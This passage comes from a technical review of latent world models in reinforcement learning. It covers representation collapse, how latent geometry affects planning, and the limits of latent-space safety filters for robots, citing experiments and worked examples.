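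Lim and colleagues tested their agent on the 26 Atari games that Schwarzer and colleagues used for SPR, with five runs per game. Its average score was similar to that of DIAMOND, an agent that applies diffusion to pixels. Each latent state has 1,024 numbers and each image has 12,288, which helps explain why training took 38 hours, compared with 98 for DIAMOND. However, they report the better result from two batch sizes for each game. Even if batch size made no difference, choosing the better of two equally noisy averages would raise the expected result by 0.56 standard errors.

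A comparison on five games held more of the agent fixed, and the full version did best. Predicting the next latent state directly, with a squared error, lowered performance, and keeping the diffusion loss from training the encoder lowered it further. The worst version used latent states from a separately trained autoencoder. The diffusion loss didn't train those latent states, so it couldn't make them collapse, but they also had to contain what the model needed for prediction.

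Diffusion may have a separate advantage when outcomes are random. The diffusion agent consistently beat DreamerV3 on three games that repeated each action a random number of times. The two agents differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Latent prediction with and without enforced spread

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of enforced spread more directly in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, although their agents received numerical robot states rather than images. The agents train on recordings without rewards, then receive a reward function and have to act on it without further training.

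An agent can approximate the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in its latent state, then use the weights to select a policy. If different situations have similar latent states, the agent can represent fewer reward functions, which directly limits what it can do.

The method, called RLDP, rescales every latent state z to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and minimizes

L = prediction error + λ‖E[zzᵀ] − I‖²

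where I is the identity matrix. If latent states spread evenly over r of the d dimensions, the squared term equals d(d − r)/r. It is zero when they use every dimension. With d = 512, it is 512 when they use half of the dimensions and 261,632 when the encoder is constant.

Without the penalty, the average cosine similarity between latent states rose during training in all four environments, even though the targets came from a delayed copy of the encoder and passed no gradient. With the penalty set to λ = 0.01, the similarity fell and the agents' returns improved significantly. The training procedure evidently prevented complete collapse but not a milder loss of variety among the latent states.

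Jajoo and colleagues measured the similarity of latent states, not their rank. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine similarity of independent pairs is the squared length of the mean vector divided by the squared length of each vector. Rising similarity therefore shows that latent states are drifting towards a common vector, but not how many dimensions they span. If half the states were u and half were −u, the average similarity would be zero even though they spanned only one dimension.

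The next table compares encoders trained with different losses on recordings of three simulated robots. The bootstrapped loss uses a form of TD learning to predict which states the agent will visit later. The scores are averages over four runs, and 100 is roughly expert level.

| Losses that train the encoder | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction | 49.0 | 54.6 | 97.5 |
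| Spread penalty | 51.4 | 56.1 | 95.1 |
| Latent prediction and spread penalty (RLDP) | 88.6 | 75.5 | 101.3 |
| Bootstrapped loss | 64.4 | 59.0 | 89.1 |
| Bootstrapped loss and spread penalty | 55.5 | 49.9 | 36.9 |
| All three | 89.5 | 49.3 | 27.1 |

Adding the penalty to latent prediction raised the score by 40 points on HalfCheetah and 21 on Hopper. On Walker2D it raised the score by 4, well within the variation between runs. The penalty alone did about as well as prediction alone on every robot. So on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the agent needed latent states that were both predictable and well spread.

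The small effect on Walker2D may be due to the data. Half of the recordings come from an expert, and the policy's training loss rewards copying the recorded actions, so an agent can do well even with mediocre latent states. Poor latent states could still do harm there, since adding the spread penalty to the bootstrapped loss lowered its score from 89.1 to 36.9. The same penalty can therefore help one loss and hurt another. Jajoo and colleagues gave all the losses equal weight, and better-chosen weights might have avoided the drop.

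They also proved a bound for the version that predicts one step ahead. If L is below λ, the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible return by at most

(DR / (1 − γ)²) √(L / (1 − √(L/λ))) + ε / (1 − γ)

where R is the largest reward in absolute value, D measures how poorly the data cover the two policies, and ε is the error in choosing the best action. The constant encoder can't exploit this bound, because its penalty puts L far above λ. In practice the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, D = R = λ = 1 and no error in choosing actions, a loss of 0.0001 still allows a shortfall of about 100, half the largest possible. The proof also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the latent numbers, which rules out selective collapse in advance.

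### Predicting latent states and images together

*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent comparison of remedies on images. Its agent, OG-SPR, does not plan with a world model. Alongside ordinary value learning, it predicts latent states five steps ahead, the next image, and the discounted sum of the next few rewards. This reward sum is a short-term value that doesn't include the agent's own estimates, so it is less noisy than a TD target.

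The agents trained on 28 simulated robot tasks for 500,000 steps, with five runs per task and a maximum score of 1,000. The normalized score is each result divided by DrQ-v2's, after subtracting the score of random play from both.

| Agent | Mean score | Mean normalized score |
|---|---|---|
| OG-SPR | 626 | 5.05 |
| Without image prediction | 615 | 4.29 |
| Without latent prediction | 608 | 2.62 |
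| Without short-term value prediction | 613 | 4.60 |
| Without adapters | 597 | 3.73 |
| MR.Q (latent prediction) | 599 | 2.84 |
| DreamerV3 | 536 | 1.94 |

OG-SPR's mean score is 4.5 percent higher than that of MR.Q, an earlier agent that uses latent prediction, but its normalized score is 78 percent higher. The gap between these percentages comes from the hardest tasks, where tiny scores produce large ratios. On humanoid walking, DrQ-v2 scored 2 and OG-SPR scored 15. If random play scored 1, OG-SPR's normalized score would be 14, even though neither agent can make the robot walk. OG-SPR's advantage on this task became substantial with longer training, and after two million steps it scored 316, while the best of the other agents scored 54.

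The adapters are two small linear layers that let the agent predict latent states without applying the loss directly to the features also used for value learning. Without the adapters, the agent's mean score was 597, lower than the 608 it reached with no latent prediction, although its normalized score was higher. Applying the loss directly seems to raise scores on the hardest tasks and lower them slightly on the others.

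Collapse probably doesn't explain most of OG-SPR's advantage. Image prediction rules out a constant encoder, but removing it lowered the mean score by only 11 points. The tasks also had no added distractions. The most plausible cause is therefore better guidance for value learning, though the experiment doesn't test this separately.

Liu and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the robot's physical state. Probes generally recovered the current state better from the latent state of the version without image prediction, while they recovered the next state better from features of the latent state and action in the version without latent prediction. The full agent came close to the version without image prediction on the current state and often fell between the two on the next state. The two losses therefore add different information, which is consistent with the improvement from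 using both.

Few comparisons report both rank and return. Ni and colleagues reported both for latent targets in MuJoCo and MiniGrid, as did Song and colleagues in their tests of R2R2. The argument that a loss prevented collapse in Dreamer-CDP and JEDI is based mainly on scores.

OG-SPR's gains did not carry over to Atari. With the same limited amount of play as in the SPR tests, its mean score was 0.81 on a scale where a human player scores 1, compared with 0.90 for MR.Q and 0.93 for an agent that predicts images. Liu and colleagues made only minimal changes to adapt the agent to game controller buttons, which may explain part of the difference.

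### When self-prediction hurts

Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, found that self-prediction can help in one environment and hurt in another. Their agent, REPPO, learns action values only from data that its current policy has just collected, and uses self-prediction as an auxiliary loss. They tested it mainly on simulated robots, probably with joint positions and velocities rather than images as input.

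In one study, researchers removed one part of the agent at a time and tested it with 131,072 and 32,768 steps of data per round of training. Self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. On average, it had little effect with the larger amount of data and helped more clearly with the smaller amount. By contrast, the agent needed its classification loss for values, which replaces the usual squared error, with both amounts of data. It also needed a limit on how far each update could change the policy.

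Voelcker and colleagues suggest that self-prediction helps the value network retain information when rewards reveal little about the state. When rewards are informative enough, the extra loss may only compete with value learning. This would explain why the loss can be harmful even if it keeps latent states well spread. It is also consistent with SPR's score dropping when Schwarzer and colleagues added a loss that pushed its vectors apart.

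The effect of the amount of data also suggests that part of the benefit comes from stabilizing value learning, since larger batches make value updates less noisy and leave less for an auxiliary loss to improve. But scarce data could also make varied features harder to learn, and scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Measuring the rank of the features at both data sizes, with and without self-prediction, would help.

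## Whether a latent space that has not collapsed supports planning

An agent that learns from rewards can keep adjusting its encoder to the task. A planner without rewards depends more on the latent space, because latent distance is its only measure of success.

### How latent distance guides a plan

LeWorldModel and its variants usually plan with the cross-entropy method:

1. The planner encodes the current image and an image of the goal, which gives z₀ and z_g.
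2. It draws about 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
3. The predictor runs forward from z₀ under each sequence and outputs a final latent state ẑ.
4. Each sequence gets the cost J = ‖ẑ − z_g‖².
5. The planner fits a new Gaussian to the 30 cheapest sequences, then repeats the search 10 to 30 times.
6. The agent carries out the resulting actions, typically 25 of them, and plans again.

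If the latent state is always a constant c, then ẑ = z_g = c and every sequence has zero cost, so the choice of the 30 lowest-cost sequences is arbitrary. A nearly constant encoder still produces tiny differences in cost, and these affect which sequences the planner selects because it uses only the order of the costs, not their size.

Selective collapse causes the same problem for some goals. Suppose a robot arm is at 0 cm on a line and a cube is at 10 cm. The goal image shows the arm at 0 and the cube at 20. The encoder records the arm's position but not the cube's. Ignoring the size of the gripper and the cube, three possible plans have these costs:

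| Plan | Arm ends at | Cube ends at | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Push the cube, then return | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Push the cube and stay there | 20 | 20 | 400 |

The encoder maps the current image and the goal image to the same latent state, so doing nothing has the lowest possible cost. The planner therefore cannot rank the second plan above doing nothing, and it rejects the third even though that plan puts the cube in the right place. The same happens with any goal that differs from the current state only in a fact the encoder omits.

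Such a planner can still succeed fairly often. Goal images usually come from recordings, where the arm tends to be next to the cube it has just moved. If the goal image shows the arm at 20, the planner sends the arm there and may push the cube along by accident. Some test cases also require almost no movement. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) sorted 300 cube-moving tests by how far the cube had to travel. LeWorldModel solved the tests that required almost no movement, but only 27 percent of the quarter with the longest distances.

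### Static backgrounds and ignored objects

A background that never changes within an episode is easy to predict, and backgrounds that differ between episodes make latent states vary. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, call the resulting failure static collapse.

An extreme case shows why SIGReg doesn't prevent it. Suppose the encoder assigns each background a random vector from a standard Gaussian and ignores everything else. The predictor can then reach zero loss by copying its input, and a batch of frames from different episodes has exactly the distribution that SIGReg targets. But all frames of one episode share a latent state. If the goal image comes from the same episode, the predicted final state matches the goal under every plan, as it does after complete collapse. Effective rank across the whole dataset would look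 ideal even though the variance within each episode would be zero.

To test this, Chen and colleagues took the cube-moving task and replaced everything at least a metre from the camera with a random photograph that stayed the same throughout each episode. The robot, cube and actions did not change. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 74 to 52 percent. Small neural networks trained to locate the cube from the latent state had an average error of 1.3 cm with the original background and 10.5 cm with the photographs. For the arm, the error rose from 2.7 to 13.0 cm. The encoder had therefore lost much of the information about these positions, or at least stored it in a form the networks couldn't decode.

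The encoder can also fail to represent a moving object. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on scenes with two balls. One ball bounces around on its own, and the agent has to move the other to a target without a collision. Across pairs of frames, latent distance had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the distance between the free ball's positions and −0.01 with the distance between the controlled ball's positions. Four-step plans brought the controlled ball to within a pixel of its target only 1.1 percent of the time. It is unclear why the encoder represented the free ball better, since the predictor receives the actions that move the controlled ball.

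Zeng and colleagues measured how often latent distance ranks physical states in the wrong order. For each frame, they picked one frame from the physically closest quarter of the data and one from the farthest quarter. On the cube task, LeWorldModel's latent space put the physically farther frame at least as close as the nearer one in 45.5 percent of comparisons, while chance would give 50 percent.

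They also restored the simulator to the moment of a bad decision and ran alternative plans from there. In one case, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal, while another candidate would have left it 1.5 cm away. The encoder assigned the real outcome of the chosen plan a cost of 207 and that of the better plan a cost of 345, so even a perfect predictor would have led to the wrong choice. The goal image also shows the arm, however, so this ranking may partly reflect where the arm ended up. In a second case, the fault was in the predictor. The encoder ranked the real outcomes correctly, with costs of 227 for the failed plan and 81 for the better one, but the predictor had estimated 3 and 55.

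*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loss of information about what actions do. SIGReg and VICReg depend on the distribution of latent states in a batch, but not on which action led to which state. Two actions with different physical effects can therefore have nearly the same predicted outcome without increasing either penalty. To measure this, Qiao and colleagues ran the same 12 action sequences from each of 100 states in the two-room task and compared the differences between predicted outcomes with the differences between the actual outcomes in the simulator. The rank correlation was 0.35 for LeWorldModel and 0.53 for their method, which adds action recovery and training on noisy images.

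With clean images, the new method raised success from 88 to 93 percent on the two-room task and from 73 to 78 percent on the cube task, but made almost no difference on Push-T or Reacher. It helped much more with altered images. Under strong noise, LeWorldModel succeeded on Push-T 15 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the new method. LeWorldModel had succeeded 96 percent of the time with clean images, so it must have had the information it needed for the task. The drop shows that its encoder is sensitive to unfamiliar images, which is a different problem from omitting the effects of actions.

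### When distance misleads the planner

A probe can recover a fact that has little influence on latent distance. Suppose the encoder in the cube example records the arm's position in full and the cube's position multiplied by 0.1. Doing nothing leaves a squared latent distance to the goal of (0.1 × 10)² = 1. Pushing the cube and returning the arm exactly to its start reduces that to 0, so the planner should select the push. But if the arm stops 2 cm short on its way back, the squared distance is 4, and the planner selects doing nothing.

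Hu and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing latent distances with distances between task-relevant physical states. On the cube task, the rank correlation for LeWorldModel was 0.00, even though their probes accurately recovered most of the task-relevant physical state. A near-zero correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that information is missing, so the two-ball result could also come from bad latent geometry.

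SCALE is an extra loss that makes latent distances follow physical ones. It equals 1 minus the correlation between squared latent distances and squared physical distances. In half of the pairs used to compute it, both states come from the same short clip, and in the other half they come from different episodes. SCALE needs the physical state during training but not during planning. The table shows the rank correlations before SCALE is added and the average success rates over five search budgets.

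| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, SCALE | Success, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 51.7 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 62.5 |
| Two rooms | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5 | 92.7 | 98.2 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 90.4 |

SCALE uses the same network and planner as LeWorldModel, so its gains support the claim that geometry matters. But across different kinds of model, a higher correlation doesn't always mean better planning. DINO-WM had a higher correlation than LeWorldModel on Push-T, Reacher and the cube task but succeeded less often. On Push-T, its prediction error was eight times LeWorldModel's, relative to the typical distance between outcomes.

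Correlations over random pairs of frames also measure more than a planner needs, because the planner only has to rank outcomes reachable from the current state within a few steps. This may be why LeWorldModel solved most of the cube tests despite a correlation of zero. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, a version trained with labels succeeded on 90 percent of Reacher trials with a correlation of only 0.008.

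Hu and colleagues prove a bound that applies to the candidate plans themselves. Let ρ be the correlation, across M plans, between the squared latent and squared physical distances to the goal, and let s be the standard deviation of the physical ones. If the predictor is perfect, the chosen plan's squared physical distance exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

2s √(M(1 − ρ)).

In a set of M numbers with standard deviation s, any two differ by at most s√(2M), so the bound is informative only when ρ is above 0.5. With 300 plans and ρ = 0.99, the bound allows an excess of 3.5s, compared with a possible maximum of 24.5s. Prediction errors add a second term to the bound.

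### Making good plans easier to find

Even when the best plan has the lowest cost, the search may not find it. Suppose each action consists of two numbers, and the first moves the latent state ten times as far as the second. A total error of 1 in the second number then adds only 0.01 to the cost, as much as an error of 0.1 in the first. Sequences with very different values of the second number have almost the same cost, so the planner needs many samples to find the right value.

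Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, add a loss that makes the angles between latent changes match the angles between the actions that caused them:

L = average over pairs of [cos(Δz₁, Δz₂) − cos(a₁, a₂)]²

In the example, the actions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but they change the latent state by (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The cosine between these changes is 0.98, so the loss for this pair is 0.96. Fu and Ning prove that in a linear latent model, under assumptions about the data, the loss reaches zero only if latent states don't change without an action and all action directions move them equally far.

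With 128 candidate sequences, the loss raised success with the cross-entropy method from 63 to 77 percent on the cube task and from 89 to 92 percent on Push-T. With MPPI, a planner that averages all the candidates and gives better-scoring ones more weight, success rose by 20 points on the cube task and 13 on Push-T. On Reacher, success with the cross-entropy method fell slightly, from 83 to 81 percent. In this task, the same action moves the arm's fingertip in different directions depending on how the joints are bent, so matching the angles between actions is a poor guide to geometry here. Actions alone predicted none of the fingertip's motion (R² = −0.01), while actions and the current state together predicted nearly all of it (0.98).

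Planning also depends on choices outside the representation loss. Terver and colleagues compared models built on frozen encoders in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025). DINO image encoders supported planning better than V-JEPA video encoders, which the researchers link to DINO's more detailed representation of objects. Training the predictor over more than one step helped, as did giving it the robot's own joint readings. The cross-entropy method with Euclidean distance was the best planner overall, while planners that followed the gradient of the cost tended to get stuck in navigation tasks. Larger networks helped on real robot data but not in the simpler simulations.

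### Do labels and motion cues solve the problem?

A better training signal for the encoder fixed most failures in the two-ball task, but it required labels from the simulator and someone to decide which objects mattered. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network to recover features of the balls' positions and sizes from the latent state. Success rose from 1.1 to 92.4 percent, and the correlation for the controlled ball rose to 0.43. On four standard tasks, the same method gained only 2 to 5 points.

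Zeng and colleagues add five losses in their method, and they tested the one that uses physical labels separately. The other four discourage sensitivity to appearance, align predicted futures with actual ones, separate the predicted effects of different actions, and train a network to remove noise from future latent states. The table also includes two methods that use no physical labels. Sub-JEPA applies the Gaussian penalty to random subspaces of the latent space instead of the whole space.

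| Success (%) | Cube | Two rooms | Reacher | Push-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 69.7 | 83.2 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 79.9 |
| With physical labels only | 80.7 | 96.3 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| PhyLatent, all five losses | 81.7 | 96.8 | 82.2 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| *Sensorimotor World Models* | 83.7 | 100.0 | 73.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Sub-JEPA | 76.8 | 94.2 | 84.8 | 89.5 | 86.3 |

Labels alone helped considerably on two tasks but lowered success on Reacher by 15 points. The full method avoided that loss, but on average it did about as well as the two methods without labels. Labels also protect only the information they describe. In the two-room task, the label was the agent's position, and PhyLatent's success dropped sharply when the background or texture changed.

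Chen and colleagues use motion instead of labels. For each step, their loss compares the predicted latent change with the changes that lead to the actual next frame and to six other frames from the same episode. The background is the same in all seven frames, so it can't help identify the right one. The method also estimates how each pixel moves and gives partial credit to frames that show similar motion.

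| Success (%) | Cube | Cube, random backgrounds | Scenes with several objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 74 | 52 | 14 |
| With motion cues | 76 | 78 | 54 |
| *Sensorimotor World Models* | 84 | 78 | 40 |
| PLDM | 65 | 62 | 38 |
| DINO-WM | 78 | 68 | 68 |

Random backgrounds did not lower the success rate of the method that uses motion cues. They lowered action recovery's success rate by 6 points, but it still matched the motion method with random backgrounds and beat it on the original cube task. In scenes with several objects, the motion method did best among the models that train their own encoder, but DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder, did better. The motion method also needs the spread penalty, SIGReg. Without it, success fell to 58 percent with random backgrounds and 14 percent with several objects.

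The method assumes a static background, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A moving camera or passing traffic would also produce motion, and the loss would train the encoder to track that motion. A stationary obstacle looks the same in every frame of an episode, so the loss does not train the encoder to record it, even if the robot has to avoid it.

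## What a safety check in latent space can establish

If a robot's latent states omit an obstacle, its planner can steer the robot into it. A latent safety filter checks every proposed action and replaces those that seem dangerous, but it often receives the same latent states as the planner, so the obstacle may be missing from its input too.

### How the filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, designed a filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to define in equations, such as spilling the contents of a bag. It works in four steps:

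1. A failure classifier gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z). Training on labelled images makes the score positive for acceptable situations and negative for failures.
2. Another network estimates the worst-case value V(z), the lowest score the robot will reach from z if it acts as safely as possible. It learns this by reinforcement learning on futures that the world model generates.
3. The predictor computes the next latent state z′ for the proposed action, and the filter accepts the action if V(z′) is above a threshold.
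4. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over and chooses the action with the highest value.

The value satisfies

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)).

Suppose a standing block scores 1, a leaning block 0.5 and a fallen block −1, and a leaning block always falls. The value of the leaning block is min(0.5, −1) = −1, so the filter rejects a push that makes the block lean, even though the classifier does not yet detect a failure. In one simulated run, the value turned negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when both had fallen.

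Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter did not worsen the results of a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the bags as similar but the predictor had never learned how the stiffer ones behave. They offer no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value can all contain errors.

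With a constant encoder, the classifier can output only one score, s. If m is the fixed margin, the training loss is (m − s) + (m + s) = 2m for any s between −m and m, so training doesn't determine whether s is positive or negative. V equals s everywhere, so the filter either accepts every action or replaces every action, and which it does is arbitrary.

### Why a filter cannot separate states on one fiber

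Suppose the encoder maps two real states, x₁ and x₂, to the same latent state z, and an action a is safe in x₁ but hazardous in x₂. A filter r(z, a) depends only on the latent state and the action, so it makes the same decision in both states. It must therefore either allow the hazardous action in x₂ or refuse the safe one in x₁.

The proof doesn't depend on how r works, so using a larger classifier or training it longer can't help. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either, because a filter that accepts action a with probability p misses the hazard with probability p and refuses the safe action with probability 1 − p. Remembering earlier latent states helps only if those states differed between the safe and hazardous cases.

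Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) turned this argument into a measurement in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They grouped recorded transitions with similar latent states and similar actions into cells, because real latent states almost never coincide exactly. They defined the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse all of these safe transitions, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

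Suppose the recordings contain 950 safe and 50 hazardous transitions, all with similar actions, and the encoder is constant. All 1,000 transitions fall into one cell, so the overlap is 100 percent. A filter that accepts everything is right 95 percent of the time but misses every hazard, and one that catches every hazard must also reject all 950 safe transitions. If a better encoder put 700 of the safe transitions in a cell without hazards, the overlap would fall to 250/950, or 26 percent.

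Overlap also depends on cell size. If every transition had its own cell, overlap would be zero for any encoder whose latent states never coincide, so comparisons between encoders need to use the same number of cells.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Most filters compute a danger score and refuse an action if the score reaches a threshold τ. Conformal calibration chooses τ from the scores of n hazards that the filter was not trained on. To miss at most a share δ of new hazards, it sets τ to the k-th smallest of these n scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 598 hazards and δ = 0.02, k is 11.

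The guarantee assumes that the new hazard comes from the same distribution as the 598 calibration hazards. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the 11th smallest calibration score is at most 11/599, or about 1.8 percent.

This holds for any encoder, including a constant one. In the example with 950 safe transitions, if the encoder is constant and all the actions are identical, every transition has the same score. τ equals that score, and the filter misses no hazards but is useless because it refuses everything. Adding a random number to each score would let through 2 percent of the safe actions, along with 2 percent of the hazards. Calibration sets the threshold, but it can't give safe and hazardous states different scores when the scoring function receives the same inputs for both.

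The bound is also an average over all hazards, so a filter can satisfy it while missing many hazards of one kind.

### Three ways to use safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball to a goal. A block stands at a random place in the maze. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

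The first design trains a classifier on the latent states of an existing world model. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. All three filters used conformal calibration with δ = 0.02. The table gives percentages.

| | Planner's latent states | Labels added to the world model | Separate safety encoder |
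|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97 | 94–96 | 44–46 |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2 | 31.8 | 16.1 |
| Goals reached | 39 | 32 | 72 |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of its goals, but 48 percent of all runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block, compared with 7 percent with the separate encoder. The other two filters lowered the collision rate further, to 4 and 1 percent, mainly because they stopped the ball so often.

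To check whether each encoder recorded the block, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent states gave the same decision within every pair, refusing the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and accepting it in both in 116. The separate encoder's filter decided correctly in both scenes in 86 percent of the pairs.

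The planner used a world model from Toso and colleagues, trained with their loss for recovering action sequences. The model failed to record the block, which confirms the concern that action recovery can omit hazards the agent doesn't control. The latent states were still good enough for planning, so they had not collapsed in general.

The comparison gives weaker evidence about where safety labels should go. The separate encoder was a convolutional network, while the other two designs used a vision transformer, so architecture may explain part of the separate encoder's lead. Each world model was trained only once, and the researchers report only one weight for the added label loss. Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can use its input. A classifier given the block's true position refused 25.9 percent of safe actions, more than the classifier on the separate encoder did.

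### Missing from the observation or dropped by the encoder

A separate encoder could recover the block because the images showed it. If two real states produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent state, and only another sensor or earlier observations can distinguish them.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) distinguish two problems that arise when facts are missing from the observation. In an estimation gap, the observation doesn't reveal whether a failure is happening now. In a prediction gap, it reveals a failure only once it happens.

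In the test of the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter with only an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, but with an added infrared camera it lifted the pan every time. In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera showed the rice only after it had spilled, but a touch sensor on the gripper could help detect whether the bottle was full.

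The researchers' diagnostic for estimation gaps is the share of uncertainty about the safety label that the latent state removes. They train a linear probe to predict the label and compute

1 − (cross-entropy of the probe) / (entropy of the labels).

The score is 0 if the probe does no better than always predicting the overall failure rate, and 1 if it is always certain and right. With 950 safe cases, 50 hazardous ones and a constant encoder, the probe can do no better than predict a 5 percent risk for every case. Its accuracy is then 95 percent, but its score is 0.

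| Input | Wax is too hot | Rice has spilled |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Infrared or touch sensor | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The measure reveals the estimation gap in the wax task, where the camera probe's accuracy of 87 percent would have looked acceptable. It doesn't reveal the prediction gap, because the camera shows rice that has already spilled. To detect the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues run the world model 16 steps ahead without new observations and compare its predicted failures with the real ones.

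Neither diagnostic shows whether the encoder dropped a fact or the observation never contained it, because both work on latent states. The block in the maze would probably score low too, although the images showed it. Training a second network directly on the observations can help separate the two cases. If that network recovers the fact, the encoder dropped it. If it fails, the fact may be missing from the observation, or the network may need more data.

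Extra sensors can help even if the robot has them only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a world model that received only camera images but had to reconstruct infrared images as well. Its score for current overheating stayed low, at 0.15, yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model apparently learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, but not how to infer the temperature. The filter intervened at more variable temperatures than the one with an infrared camera.

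For the bottle, the researchers used conformal calibration with a target of 12 percent missed spills. The filter let the robot pour from a full bottle in 7 of 50 trials with the touch sensor and 7 of 50 without it. But it allowed harmless pouring from an empty bottle in 60 percent of trials with touch and only 18 percent without. Calibration kept the rate of missed spills about the same, and the missing touch data led to more refusals.

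### What uncertainty estimates detect

A filter could also refuse actions whenever its world model is uncertain. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure. The score in the value equation becomes

min(ℓ(z), κ(ε − u))

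where u is the disagreement, ε the largest acceptable disagreement and κ a positive constant. The robot therefore avoids situations that its training data don't cover. When a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack, the failure rate was 41 percent without a filter, 30 percent with the ordinary latent filter and 20 percent with this one. The share of runs that ended without either success or failure rose from 1 to 8 percent.

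The disagreement u depends only on the latent state and action, so it can't distinguish between states that the encoder maps to the same latent state. With a constant encoder, all the networks learn to predict the same constant, so they agree, at least for familiar actions. The filter would then treat their predictions as reliable because the encoder has collapsed.

A fact missing from the observation can make the next latent state look random, as the rice does when it suddenly appears. Seo and colleagues deliberately exclude this kind of uncertainty because including it would make their filter reject too many harmless actions. If all the networks predict the same mixture of outcomes, their predictions don't differ. The method detects gaps in the training data, which may or may not coincide with a missing fact.

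The conformal bound doesn't cover missed hazards either. Calibrating ε on familiar data limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar transition as familiar.

### Margins for a formal guarantee

A safety check can become a proof if it uses a barrier function b(z), which is positive in the region where the robot should stay. The controller must keep b from falling faster than αb, where α is a chosen rate. This limit approaches zero as b does, so b can't become negative if the latent model is exact.

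Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, extend this to models with errors. Let μ be the largest difference between the true and predicted rates of change of the latent state, and let L be the steepest slope of b. Along the robot's actual path,

db/dt ≥ −αb − Lμ

so b can fall no lower than −Lμ/α. The designer can compensate by keeping b above zero by that margin.

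The guarantee also requires that no unsafe real state maps into the certified latent region. A constant encoder has no model error, but if any real state is unsafe, only an empty region can satisfy this requirement.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, add a second margin for encoders that drop information. Let h(x) be the true safety of a real state x, with negative values for unsafe states. Choose a reference state on each fiber. The fiber defect D(z) is the largest amount by which h falls below the reference state's value among the states on that fiber that the robot can reach. If b(z) is never higher than the reference state's true safety, then

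h(x) ≥ b(z) − D(z).

Suppose the encoder records x₁ but not x₂, and h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂. The action changes only x₁, so a latent model can predict x₁ perfectly. The robot starts at x₁ = 0, with x₂ between 0 and 0.1, and takes no action. If x₂ shrinks over time, it never exceeds 0.1. With x₂ = 0 as the reference, the fiber defect is then at most 0.05, so a small margin is enough.

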